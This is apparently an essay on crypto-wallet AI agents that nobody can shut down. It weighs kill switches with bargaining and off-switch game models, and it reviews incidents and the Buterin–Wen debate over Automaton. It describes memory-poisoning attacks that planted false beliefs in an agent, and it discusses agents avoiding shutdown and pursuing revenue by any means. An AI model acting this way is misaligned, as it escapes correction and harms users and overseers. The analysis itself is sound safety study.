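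DAOs are the obvious alternative, but most give people votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, which favours the rich, and few members take part. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (2024) proposes that AI agents help by analysing voting patterns and informing members' decisions, but warns that careless use could drain resources and erode trust. The founder of a DePIN company, describing the problem with token-based communities, told Hu and colleagues that "the horror of crypto is that everything becomes a market." If an agent's community consists of people who bought its token, they may care more about the token's price than about any public purpose.

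### Escaping pressure on the deployer

Anyone who can stop an agent is a target for pressure. A government can threaten them, a competitor can bribe them, and a thief can try to extort the wallet key from them. Deployers who have given up both the key and the power to stop the agent can truthfully say they cannot comply. This matters most to people who live under repressive governments or are publicly associated with an agent that holds a lot of money.

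Control can bring legal responsibility too. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had not launched a particular coin, but that "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". He wasn't arguing for giving up control, but developers who share his view have an incentive to do so to avoid responsibility. Qu and colleagues write that some developers may release agents with independent wallets and little outside control, which would make their builders hard to identify.

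The protection works only if the person applying the pressure believes the deployer is powerless. An extortionist who can't read a remote attestation, or who suspects a hidden back door, may carry out the threat anyway. Legal protection is uncertain too. Prosecutors have pursued developers of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes crypto payments to hide where they came from. Allen and colleagues explain that the dispute is about whether the developers were running a service, not about their having written contracts that nobody can change. Even if a deployer did escape responsibility, the people the agent harmed would have lost the one person able to help them. Users and bystanders therefore don't share the deployer's selfish reason for giving up control.

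### Art and curiosity

Some people build these agents to see what happens. Truth Terminal began as performance art, and Hu and colleagues describe the project that produced tee_hee_he as an artistic experiment. Qu and colleagues compare such projects with Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU (a project to write a free operating system), which began as experiments rather than as ways to make a profit. Few people could have said at the time what the web would be good for. The lack of human control can also be the point of an artwork, since an audience may react differently to a bot if they suspect that a person controls it.

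An experiment of this kind can still have an end date. The makers of tee_hee_he arranged to get its account back after a week, which was long enough to make their point. An artist who wants the work to run indefinitely needs a further justification, particularly because it can affect people who did not choose to take part. Two interviewees warned that an agent with a wallet and a social media account can persuade people and mobilise money without taking any physical action.

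None of the participants quoted by Hu and colleagues makes the more radical argument that computation cannot be unsafe because a program only turns one set of symbols into another. A developer at a blockchain-risk research organisation came close to the opposite view, warning that agents can set themselves harmful goals and that "it will be hard to argue they are just neutral technology". The symbols a program produces can include payments if it holds a wallet key.

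### Does the case for unstoppable tools cover agents?

Developers first made many of these arguments about tools such as ledgers and encrypted messaging. Anyone can read a ledger's rules before relying on it, the computers that maintain it apply the same rules to everybody, and senders decide where their money goes. Someone with the power to override the ledger could reverse a theft, but could also block payments to a political opponent. Supporters of unstoppable ledgers consider blocked payments the greater danger, and they can accept being unable to reverse thefts because the ledger does only what its rules describe.

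A language model makes this harder to accept. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts a Bitcoin miner, which follows a protocol to assemble transactions into blocks, with an AI agent, which may revise its plan, interpret ordinary language and choose whom to deal with. Remote attestation can confirm which model the agent is running, but not what the model will decide in an untested situation. Tomasz Stanczak, founder of the Ethereum software company Nethermind, made a similar comparison at the 2025 summit. He described code as strict and almost free of mistakes, but said that an agent built on a language model "hallucinates and makes surprising decisions".

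The developer who trusted AIs not to trick people also considered such agents "a better fit for evolving social rules" than fixed code. An unstoppable contract will apply an outdated rule forever, while an agent might respond sensibly when circumstances change. This flexibility is a good reason to let a model make decisions, but it doesn't follow that nobody should be able to correct them. Giving an agent more freedom to adapt also means its users can know less beforehand about what they are making permanent.

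Another defence is that the agent remains a tool because a human chose its goal. Qu and colleagues assume in their analysis that a human sets a fixed goal, but they let the agent choose its methods. They warn that an agent told to earn revenue may discover that illegal work pays better than legal work, even if its deployer never considered this. Telling an agent to make money leaves most of the important choices to the model, unlike sending a payment on a ledger, where the sender chooses the amount and the recipient.

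Buterin seems to make a similar distinction. He wants tools that keep working after their makers leave, but at the summit he described "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". His later objection to Automaton is consistent with both positions.

The case for unstoppable tools carries over best to agents with very few possible actions, such as Freysa and Costanza. The model can only take actions on a short list, which people can read in advance as they would read the rules of a ledger. They can work out the worst result the list permits, such as Costanza wasting all its money, and decide whether to accept it knowing that no human could intervene. Nobody could do the same for an agent as versatile as Automaton. An agent meant to take over human judgement in a community or an investment fund would have to handle situations its makers did not foresee, so it would be closer to Automaton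 than to a ledger.

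## Does giving up the off-switch make an agent more trustworthy?

The most serious argument for agents that their makers cannot control comes from the economics of bargaining. People can gain by giving up a power, because others may then be willing to deal with them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". For example, someone willing to pay $20,000 for a house could make a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. The seller would then know that holding out for more is pointless.

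Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right helps a company because people hesitate to lend to it, or sign a contract with it, if it can break its word freely. An anonymous developer can't offer this reassurance, since depositors would not know whom to sue. Locking the wallet key in an enclave might reassure them instead.

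### A deposit of 100

Suppose a user can deposit 100 with a trading agent. The agent will earn 10, of which the deployer keeps a fee of 2, so the user gains 8. The user and the deployer will never deal with each other again.

A selfish deployer who can take the user's 100 will prefer it to a fee of 2. A user who foresees this won't deposit the money, and both get nothing. If the deployer cannot take the money, the user deposits it and gains 8, and the deployer earns 2, so the deployer is better off without the option to take it. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure, in which both players would like to cooperate but whoever moves second gains by cheating. A binding promise from one player is enough to solve the problem, because the other can then safely move first.

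Users don't need to be certain that the deployer is a thief to stay away. If a user thinks the deployer will steal with probability $p$, depositing pays on average only when

$$8(1-p) - 100p > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{8}{108} \approx 7.4\%.$$

A deployer whom users consider 90% likely to be honest would therefore get no deposits. Honest deployers lose business because users can't tell them apart from thieves, so they have a reason to give up the key even if they would never misuse it.

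Giving up the off-switch builds trust only if users can see and understand the commitment. Otherwise it is what Schelling calls "a needless surrender of flexibility". Remote attestation provides evidence of what code is running, but few depositors can read source code, so most have to rely on someone else's check. The commitment must also be hard to undo. In the house sale, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, if a DAO can change an agent's code, a deployer who owns most of the votes can undo the commitment.

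Deployers may also be able to profit at users' expense without the key. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no insider can suddenly sell off the agent's tokens. But the deployer could hold the same tokens in another wallet and sell those. The deployer also wrote the agent's instructions, so is well placed to know what would persuade the model to buy something worthless.

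### When reputation or the law is enough

Most people who give money to a fund manager don't insist that the manager be physically unable to steal it. They rely partly on the manager's wish to keep earning fees. Suppose users return every round as long as the deployer stays honest, and let $\delta$ be the value that the deployer places on a payment next round, as a fraction of the same payment today. An impatient deployer, or one who expects to close the business soon, has a lower $\delta$. Honesty pays if all present and future fees are worth at least as much as the deposit:

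$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 100, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 0.98.$$

This condition is hard to meet. A 10% return in a year would be good for an agent, and few businesses value next year's income at 98% of this year's. Having more users does not help, because the amount available to steal grows as fast as the fees. An anonymous deployer can also start again under a new name. And users can't punish theft they don't recognise. A deployer might hide it by having the agent lose money to an account the deployer secretly owns, then blaming the market.

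Schelling suggested building trust in small steps. Two people who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither ever risks much. A user could likewise start with a deposit of 10, which limits the user's loss and gives a deployer who hopes for bigger deposits a reason to behave well. But the temptation to misbehave returns once the bigger deposits arrive.

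Legal penalties can deter a deployer who has no long-term plans. If a thief faces a probability $c$ of paying a total penalty $F$, including the return of the stolen money, honesty is at least as profitable as theft when $cF \ge 98$. The penalty must therefore be at least 196 if the chance of being caught is one in two, and at least 980 if it is one in ten. A company with assets and named directors can face penalties on that scale. Schelling noted that a contractor who can't pay damages may be unable to make a deal at all. An anonymous developer is in much the same position.

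Such a developer could put up a bond, money that they forfeit if they cheat. In *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, one contributor proposes that the operators who run an agent's computations post bonds and that the agent's actions take effect only after a delay. Operators would lose their bonds if an honest majority disagreed with their result, or if someone submitted a cryptographic proof that it was wrong. In the deposit game, a bond of 98 would be enough to prevent theft. But a deployer who could earn more than about 2% a round by investing that money elsewhere would be better off not posting the bond.

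These safeguards can add up. Future fees worth 40 to the deployer, a bond of 30 and an expected legal penalty of 28 would together make theft unprofitable. Surrendering control is therefore most useful when the other safeguards are weak, as with an anonymous deployer who holds large deposits beyond the reach of any court. A regulated fund manager would gain much less from it.

### Taking, altering and halting

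Users in the deposit game stay away because the deployer can take their money. If the deployer could halt the agent but not take the money, and halting returned every deposit to its owner, then halting would cost the deployer the fee of 2 and bring in nothing, so the deployer would let the agent run.

| Powers the deployer keeps | What the deployer would do with a deposit | What the user does | User's gain | Deployer's gain |
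|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the money; halt the agent | Take the 100 | Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Halt the agent and return the money | Let the agent run | Deposits | 8 | 2 |
| None | Has no choice to make | Deposits | 8 | 2 |

Both sides are better off when the deployer cannot take the money, and also removing the deployer's power to halt the agent makes no further difference. The commitment argument therefore supports an agent whose deployer cannot take its users' money, but does not by itself support an agent that nobody can stop. It also counts against letting the deployer alter the agent at will, since that would restore the power to take the money.

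Hu and colleagues write that a kill switch "defeats the purpose of trustlessness" because it preserves centralised human control. That is true if the purpose is to remove all human control, but not if the purpose is to protect deposits and the switch can only return them to their owners.

The switch must return the money automatically, though. If halting the agent left the deposits locked inside, whoever held the switch could deprive users of the full 100 without being able to spend any of it. Returning money can be difficult when an agent has open trades or loans. The stablecoin project MakerDAO, now called Sky, had an emergency shutdown procedure meant to close positions and return collateral to users, but has since dropped it. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a study of emergency powers in crypto systems, Elem and Talmon (2026) use the case to show how hard such mechanisms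 are to maintain, because someone might trigger them maliciously and unwinding every position takes enormous coordination.

Users can also protect their money from whoever runs the agent's server without giving up control. In one design from the Ethereum forum, the wallet key stays on the user's phone. The server sends the phone each proposed transaction with a cryptographic proof that the agreed code produced it, and the phone signs only if the proof is valid. The user can stop all payments by turning off the phone. Such proofs are still extremely hard to produce for advanced models. Splitting the key among several servers, as Buterin proposed in 2013, is more practical, but each server would have to run its own copy of the agent.

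These designs fit the broader conclusion of *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that financial agents become valuable when people can safely delegate more actions to them, not when they have as much autonomy as possible.

### How someone could abuse the power to halt

A defender of unstoppable agents can reply that the table makes halting look harmless because it leaves out what a deployer might gain from halting. For instance, the deployer might threaten to halt the agent unless each user pays 5. A user would rather pay and keep 3 than lose the gain of 8.

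Schelling's analysis of threats suggests that the deployer's threat to halt the agent would often fail. Carrying it out would cost the deployer the fee of 2, so users might not believe it. The threat is more convincing from someone with no fee to lose, such as a thief who has stolen the key to the switch. It is also more frightening if halting would force the agent to sell its investments at a bad time.

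A deployer with an off-switch could manipulate the market without anyone having to believe a threat. If the agent has its own token, the deployer could bet on a fall in the token's price and then halt the agent. Halting is worthwhile if the bet pays more than the fee. Like any power a deployer keeps, the switch also gives governments someone to pressure.

Companies that issue tokens already use comparable powers on a large scale. Elem and Talmon report that in January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze to date. They also report that the issuer of a token called WLFI blacklisted $107 million held by the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Whether or not these decisions were justified, they show how much money a single company can immobilise. But these companies froze particular accounts, and someone holding a switch that could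 only halt the whole agent and refund everyone could not single out one user.

The defender's reply is sound, but how much it supports depends on what the agent is for. A user of the trading agent who gets the 100 back has lost only the expected gain of 8, plus any loss from a forced sale. But an agent that republishes banned newspapers promises its readers that it will keep publishing, and refunding their donations would do little to make up for stopping. Anyone who can halt that agent can break the promise, so the commitment argument does support taking this power away from the deployer. The power could still be safe with someone else, or with several people who hold it jointly.

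Elem and Talmon propose a formula for weighing the harm of having an emergency power against the harm of lacking one. For a mechanism $m$,

$$\text{ExpectedCost}(m) = \text{CentralizationCost}(m) + \sum_h \Pr[h]\,\big(\text{Time}(m)\cdot\text{DamageRate}(h) + \text{BlastRate}(m)\big).$$

The first term is the trust a project loses because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. The sum runs over the possible types of incident, $h$. For each, it multiplies the probability of the incident by the damage done before the mechanism contains it, plus the disruption the mechanism itself causes. The defender is in effect claiming that the first term is large.

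There is little evidence on how much trust an agent loses by having an off-switch. Elem and Talmon used a program that rates the tone of a text from −1 to +1. Fifty Twitter posts about emergency pauses averaged −0.128, while fifty about recovering stolen money averaged +0.236. People may dislike the power to pause but welcome what it achieves. The posts don't show whether anyone refused to deposit money because a switch existed, and Elem and Talmon call the terms of their formula "structured thinking tools" rather than quantities a designer can measure with confidence.

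### Losses to insiders and losses nobody could stop

Elem and Talmon also compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They count $9.6 billion in losses from 601 technical attacks in which someone could in theory have intervened, for example by pausing a contract or freezing an account. They judge that intervention was not technically feasible in another 94 incidents, which cost $7.41 billion. The remaining ten, collapses such as that of the Terra cryptocurrency, cost $61.8 billion.

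These figures don't show whether insiders or missing switches have done more harm. The $7.41 billion combines losses from rug pulls, which are a reason to take powers away from insiders, with losses from bugs in contracts that nobody could pause, which are a reason to keep a switch. It also includes phishing, which has little to do with insiders or switches. The collapses include the exchange FTX, whose founder was convicted in 2023 of defrauding its customers. Elem and Talmon name failures of access control among the most frequent causes of attacks, but they give no separate total for stolen administrator keys.

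The $9.6 billion is also far more than off-switches would have saved. Elem and Talmon examined 52 interventions closely and scored how well each contained the damage. The median score was 26% for interventions aimed at particular accounts or features, and 10% for those that stopped a whole application or network. Someone also has to notice the attack first, which took six days in the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022.

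One theft allows a more direct comparison between systems that could be paused and systems that couldn't. The crypto exchange Balancer's team could pause some of its token pools for a fixed period, after which the pools would become immutable. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in these pools. According to Rekt News' *Balancer*, emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. The pause periods of the version 5 pools had expired, and the attacker continued to drain pools on several blockchains. On the day of the attack, Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported that the security firm Cyvers estimated the losses at about $128 million. Balancer's later figure was $94.8 million.

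The two versions came from the same company and faced the same attack, so the difference in outcome is good evidence that giving up the power to pause can be expensive. It doesn't show how often this happens. Most of the time, letting that power expire causes no losses, and nobody counts the abuses of it that the expiry may have prevented.

In October 2024, attackers used keys on compromised hardware wallets to steal $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital. Radiant's DAO Council contained the attack within two hours by pausing the service on three blockchains. The case supports removing or restricting keys that can move users' money while keeping a way to halt the system.

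Removing the power to take money also has a drawback. After the Balancer attack, a seven-member group at StakeWise, another crypto service, recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements. The group could have used the same power against an honest user, and StakeWise's team started a vote to give it up. Victims can sometimes recover money without that power. Euler Finance had no immediate way for an administrator to intervene when attackers drained $197 million in March 2023, but negotiation secured the return of funds.

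### Trusting the model instead

These cases involved fixed code. A language model is less predictable, and sealing one in creates what Hu and colleagues call a "trustless-versus-trustworthy" paradox. Users must trust the model instead of the operator, and the measures that keep the operator out also prevent anyone from correcting the model.

Hu and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to the extent that it is likely to behave as expected, and as trustless if users need not believe in any single third party. They add that trustlessness often only moves trust elsewhere, such as to code or hardware. Sealing an agent can make it more trustless without improving its decisions.

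A developer told Hu and colleagues that "the only cure" for the fear that someone might hijack an agent is to run it in an enclave, with a cryptographic proof of each decision. But the same developer described how adversaries flooded a Spore.fun agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. An attestation of the agent's code would have remained valid throughout the attack.

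The deposit game can show when sealing an agent is worth this risk. Suppose that a deployer who can take the money does so 4% of the time, and that a person with a switch catches three-quarters of the model's failures early enough to return the deposit. Each remaining failure loses the full 100. Suppose also that nobody abuses the power to halt. These numbers are invented.

| Who can intervene | User's average gain if the model fails 8% of the time | User's average gain if it fails 1% of the time |
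|---|---|---|
| A deployer who can take the money or halt the agent | 1.04 | 3.35 |
| Nobody | −0.64 | 6.92 |
| Someone who can only halt the agent and return the money | 5.36 | 7.67 |

Users do better with a sealed agent than with a deployer who has full control if the model is reliable. With the unreliable model, they do worse with the sealed agent and would be better off keeping their money. A switch that can only return deposits gives users the best result with either model. With the reliable model, whoever holds this switch would have to halt the agent without good reason about one time in ten before users were better off with no switch.

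## What can go wrong when nobody can intervene?

A faulty agent on an ordinary server does damage until its owner notices and steps in. If nobody can step in, the fault lasts until the agent runs out of money or an outside supplier cuts it off. Developers are unlikely to find every fault before launch. The people Hu and colleagues interviewed had not fully anticipated many of the problems they faced after launching decentralised agents. One of them, who works on blockchain risk, compared the danger to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

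### Errors that repeat

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical trading agent, confuses two tokens that share a name and buys the worthless one. A random mistake would affect only one trade, but if the model reliably misreads the page that lists the tokens, Heron will make the same purchase whenever the page comes up. Hu and colleagues point out that such agents cannot truly learn from experience, because the software stores negative feedback as notes without changing the underlying model. A note about the bad purchase might help, but the same model that made the mistake would have to interpret it.

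Software can block some errors before they cost money. *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), describes how the toolkit ElizaOS scores the risk of each proposed transaction, based on the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks those that fall below a trust threshold. But someone has to choose that threshold, and if they choose badly, nobody can correct it on a sealed agent.

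### Betty's token

Outsiders can also cause a fault deliberately. Spammers convinced a Spore.fun agent that it owned "Betty's token". The developer who described the attack to Hu and colleagues called it "classic memory poisoning".

These attacks exploit the way agents remember. A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the software around it saves notes on what the agent has read and done. Before each decision, the software looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can send the agent a message can try to get a sentence into its notes. A single false claim about Betty's token might never be retrieved, but if the notes contain hundreds, a search for what the agent owns will probably return several, and they will seem to confirm one another.

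The attackers did not need the wallet key or access to the enclave. The blockchain correctly recorded the agent's holdings throughout. A rule making the agent check that record before relying on any claim of ownership would probably have stopped them, but someone would have had to add the rule.

The developer's short account mentions no financial loss. But an agent that treats a token as its own may promote it to followers or spend money supporting its price, and people who already hold the token can then sell at a profit.

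If someone had halted the agent, the false belief would still have been in its notes when it restarted. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through experience, finds that controls that stop an action usually don't repair the memory that led to it. A full repair requires the power to edit the agent's memory, and anyone with that power could also plant a false belief. Letting people delete notes but not write them would be safer, although they could still delete a warning.

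The survey also separates several attacks that people tend to group as memory poisoning. Some get a false entry into the memory from outside, as the spammers did. Others use a trigger, such as a particular phrase, to make the agent retrieve an existing entry. Still others plant an entry that has no effect until later. Delayed attacks are a particular problem for an agent meant to run for years, because an attacker could plant the entry while the agent's wallet is nearly empty and trigger it once the wallet is full.

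The false entry can be in the agent's memory from the start. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, warns that an agent may permanently keep a harmful starting memory if that memory also improves its short-term results. A dishonest deployer could plant such a memory to profit from the agent after giving up its key. Remote attestation would reveal the memory only if it covered the starting memory as well as the code, and users would still have to recognise the entry as harmful.

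### Goals that reward the wrong thing

An agent can also do damage by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Sigil Wen's Automaton has to pay for its own computing. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, describes the agent as "seeking any path to revenue" when its balance is critical.

Wen's team anticipated the risk and gave every Automaton a "constitution" of three ranked laws, which the agent cannot edit and passes on to its copies. The first law forbids harming or deceiving people and takes priority over the agent's survival. If the agent is unsure whether an action would cause harm, it must not act. These instructions are sensible, but the model has to interpret them. An agent about to run out of money might classify a misleading advertisement as honest marketing, and nothing in the constitution would correct that judgement. The creator has the right to audit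 every change the agent makes to itself. An audit could reveal the problem, but it would not give the creator any means of fixing it.

Wu Shuo Blockchain argues that making an agent's survival depend on income gives it a proxy goal in place of what people actually want from it. The proxy may also strengthen any tendency in the model to avoid being shut down.

Attention is another poor proxy. Hu and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents adapt their stories to attract investors, the money brings more attention, and the attention leads to more of the same stories. An agent that measures success by its token's price would count a popular falsehood as a success. Whoever deploys a sealed agent has to get the goal right before launch, because they can't rewrite it after noticing the problem a month later, as they could with an ordinary agent.

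### A fixed agent in a changing world

Even a good goal can become outdated. Heron's instructions might treat a stablecoin as worth a dollar, which is reasonable until its issuer runs into trouble. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls agents "feralized" when they keep running after the people they worked for die. Those people might have changed their wishes had they lived, and the agent has no way to find out.

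An agent that uses a language model can adapt to some changes by reading the news, but this also exposes it to more text from strangers. Heron would miss a report that the stablecoin's issuer was insolvent if it read only price data, but reading everything could lead it to act on a fake report.

Attackers also improve while the agent stays the same. Users can check a sealed agent only if its code is public. If the model is also open-weight, an attacker can run a private copy and try messages until one works. A developer would normally repair the agent after the first successful attack, but if no one can, the same message could work repeatedly until the wallet is empty.

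### What the known incidents show

The incidents reported in 2025 and 2026 show that these weaknesses are real, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The Spore.fun story comes from one developer, who didn't say how many other agents ignored similar spam. Players talked Freysa into paying out, but the game was designed for them to try.

Two losses came up in the February 2026 arguments over Automaton. CryptoRank's *'This is wrong,' Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million because of an error in code that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had partly written. This is evidence that mistakes in AI-written code can be expensive, but the error was in a contract's fixed code, so we can infer little from it about how well a model manages a wallet. Cookie's *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*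 (2026) describes the theft of $50,000 in fee income from DAIMON, a project related to the Web4 trend. Many people suspected the project's own developer, but the matter was unresolved when Cookie wrote.

Figures for Automaton mostly measure interest. Nancy's *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (2026) reports that it had more than 18,000 registered agents within days. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, says that each time he added $1,000 in server credits, agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. Wen was vague about which agents were making money. He expected most to fail and a few to do very well, as with startups.

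Romandini and colleagues call agents that pursue open-ended financial goals "largely experimental". Anyone who launches one without an off-switch is therefore taking a risk of unknown size.

### What an off-switch is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, offers a way to value human intervention. A robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to a human. The human knows this value, but the robot does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty by having "Nature" draw $U_a$ at random before play begins. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or let the human decide whether the action goes ahead.

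A human who always chooses correctly allows the action when $U_a$ is positive and stops it when $U_a$ is negative. Without the human, the robot can only go by the average. The value of the off-switch is the difference:

$$V = E[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(E[U_a], 0).$$

$V$ is never negative. It is zero if the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad, since the human would then have nothing to add.

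Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot has reason to let a human switch it off if it is uncertain about what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. A deployer who launches an unstoppable agent makes that choice for it in advance, ruling out shutdown for every action it will ever take. The agent could still ask people for advice, but it could ignore them, and it might not ask when it was confidently wrong.

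Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. If the agent always acts, the average value is $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$. If a perfectly informed human stops the action in the bad case, the average rises to $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$, so the off-switch is worth 5.

Real people make mistakes. If the human stops a share $h$ of bad actions but also blocks a share $f$ of good ones, the value of the off-switch becomes

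$$V = 5h - 9.5f.$$

There are so many good actions that a person who stops every bad one still does more harm than good if they also block over 53% of the good ones. The table also shows what happens if the human is slow or corrupt.

| Who can stop the action | Average value | Gain from the off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.5 | 0 |
| A perfectly informed, honest person | 9.5 | 5 |
| Someone who stops 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones | 7.55 | 3.05 |
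| Someone who decides by tossing a coin | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| Someone who stops bad actions after half the harm | 7 | 2.5 |
| Someone whose approval takes so long that good actions are worth 7 instead of 10 | 6.65 | 2.15 |
| Someone who is perfectly informed but takes a bribe to block everything one time in five | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Someone who is perfectly informed but steals 100 one time in ten | −1.45 | −5.95 |

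The last two rows show that the value of the off-switch depends heavily on what a corrupt person can do besides block actions. A person who can only block actions would have to be corrupt more than half the time for the off-switch to be worse than having none. If the same person could also steal 100, being corrupt about 5% of the time would be enough.

Speed matters less when a fault is permanent. Suppose 5% is instead the chance that an agent has a permanent fault and loses 100 on every action, while a sound agent earns 10 each time. Over 100 actions, an agent that nobody can stop earns 450 on average. If a person can stop a faulty agent after its first loss, the average rises to 945. If the agent acted only once, that person would be too late to help. An off-switch can therefore be valuable even when blockchain payments are too fast for anyone to stop the first one.

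### Buterin and Wen

Wen's case for Automaton starts from the view that a lack of permission holds AI back, since a person still has to log in, provide credentials or approve payments. According to CryptoRank, he announced on X on 17 February 2026 that he had created the first AI able to cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. In an accompanying manifesto, he predicted that AI agents would soon outnumber human users of the internet many times over. Cookie reports that he considered this economically inevitable because the cost of running capable models was falling quickly.

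Buterin's reply on 19 February began, "Bro, this is wrong." He objected mainly to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. Nancy explains the idea in terms of a loop in which people observe an AI system's actions, then correct it or intervene. The longer an agent runs before anyone's judgement can affect it, the further it can drift from what people want.

Buterin expected Wen's approach to produce "slop" for now, meaning low-quality output that solves no useful problem and is not even much fun. Once AI became powerful enough to be truly dangerous, he warned, the approach would be "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome". He did not claim that Automaton itself was dangerous yet, or explain how an agent that earns money and copies itself would bring about such an outcome.

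Buterin also disputed that Automaton was self-sovereign, because it relied on OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Wen was encouraging people to ignore their dependence on central providers, which Ethereum exists to fight. He was right about Automaton, but this objection is in tension with his first. Moving the agent to an open-weight model on decentralised hardware would make it more sovereign, but would also remove the companies best placed to stop it. Together, the two objections suggest that better engineering would not satisfy Buterin and that he wanted Wen to change his aim.

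Buterin answered the argument from inevitability by saying that exponential progress would happen whatever anyone did, so people should concentrate on choosing its direction. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes him as saying that "the point of ethereum is to set us free", meaning humans. In January 2025 he had already contrasted independent, self-replicating AI with "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that strengthen the people using them. ForkLog reports that he has suggested an open market of competing AI models, with a human jury to evaluate them, as one way to keep people involved.

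Buterin was not asking Ethereum to block such projects. According to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Affirms Ethereum's Neutrality, Defends His Right to Criticize*, he said that people can use Ethereum without sharing his views on AI and that criticising an application isn't censorship.

In the interview, according to TBPN Digest's summary, Wen acknowledged that agents might waste users' money or exploit the way platforms pay for content. He argued that developing them as open-source software, where a community can watch, was safer than letting them emerge in private. Publishing the code does help outsiders find flaws, but it doesn't show them what thousands of running agents are doing, and Wen himself said that agents with profitable strategies had reason to keep those strategies secret. Even if people could see everything, they would still need a way to intervene.

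Others defended the experiment more directly. Nancy quotes Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, who thought it futile to tell people what not to build and wanted developers to shape the platforms on which sovereign agents run. This works only if the platforms keep some power over the agents. Nader Dabit, formerly of the crypto company Eigen Labs, said the industry needed more crazy experiments and should let bad ideas die naturally. But an agent that nobody can stop may keep running after people lose interest in the idea, especially if it has money. The media company Bankless thought Automaton was worth testing in a controlled environment, which supports studying such agents while someone can still end the test.

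### Weak agents, small wallets and bad controllers

The simplest defence of today's unstoppable agents is that they are too weak to do much harm. Cookie reports that critics called Automaton's "autonomous evolution" a scam because it amounted to updating software packages and switching models. If they are right, Buterin's irreversible outcome is a long way off. But Automaton is designed to adopt better models as they appear, so its weakness at launch is a poor guide to what it will be able to do later. The defence is stronger for an agent such as Costanza, which runs one fixed model and has only four possible actions. Costanza will not become more capable on its own, although it may become easier to fool.

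An agent's funds can also limit the damage it does. Conway Research writes of its agents, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In the example of the lasting fault, suppose the agent's wallet holds 1,000 and nobody can lose more than this. The worst case over 100 actions is then a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000. An agent that nobody can stop is worth 900 on average, compared with 945 for one that a person can halt after the first loss. The limit reduces the value of the off-switch from 495 to 45.

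This is a strong argument for keeping wallets small if the agent can damage only what is in its wallet. It doesn't apply if the agent publishes someone's medical records or persuades thousands of followers to buy a fraudulent token, since the harm to other people could far exceed what the agent owns. The limit also doesn't reliably remove a bad agent, since somebody may keep topping up its wallet, and a harmful agent might be very profitable.

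Defenders can also point out that human controllers do harm. DAIMON's developer is suspected of stealing the fees, and in the calculations above, a controller who steals even occasionally can be worse than no controller. But if the developer did steal the fees, denying the developer access to them would have prevented the theft, even if the developer could still shut the project down.

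## Does building such agents set a dangerous precedent?

An agent that does no harm itself could still make dangerous agents more likely in four ways. Harmless early agents may make it seem normal to build agents that no one can stop. The hosting, payment and identity services built for them may also serve harmful or escaped systems. Competition may push builders to remove off-switches from their agents, and people may later put capable models into designs made for weak ones. Any of these could happen without the others, and none counts against a deployer unless the deployer's agent changes what would have happened without it.

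### The agents that people fear

The precedent argument is that releasing unstoppable agents on purpose helps agents that escape. In a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down, which covers both kinds. Such agents may also have crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools.

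The survey gives three reasons to expect severe harm. Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited unknown software flaws by itself. The rewards used in training capture people's aims imperfectly, so an agent released for a good purpose may still do damage. And agents with very different goals tend to find the same things useful, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, which is known as instrumental convergence. Ordinary agents pose these dangers too, but their operators can shut those agents down.

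Qu and colleagues define a "self-sovereign agent" as a system at the highest of their four levels. It works without real-time human oversight, supports itself, copies itself and adapts to new conditions. The definition does not require an enclave or a smart contract.

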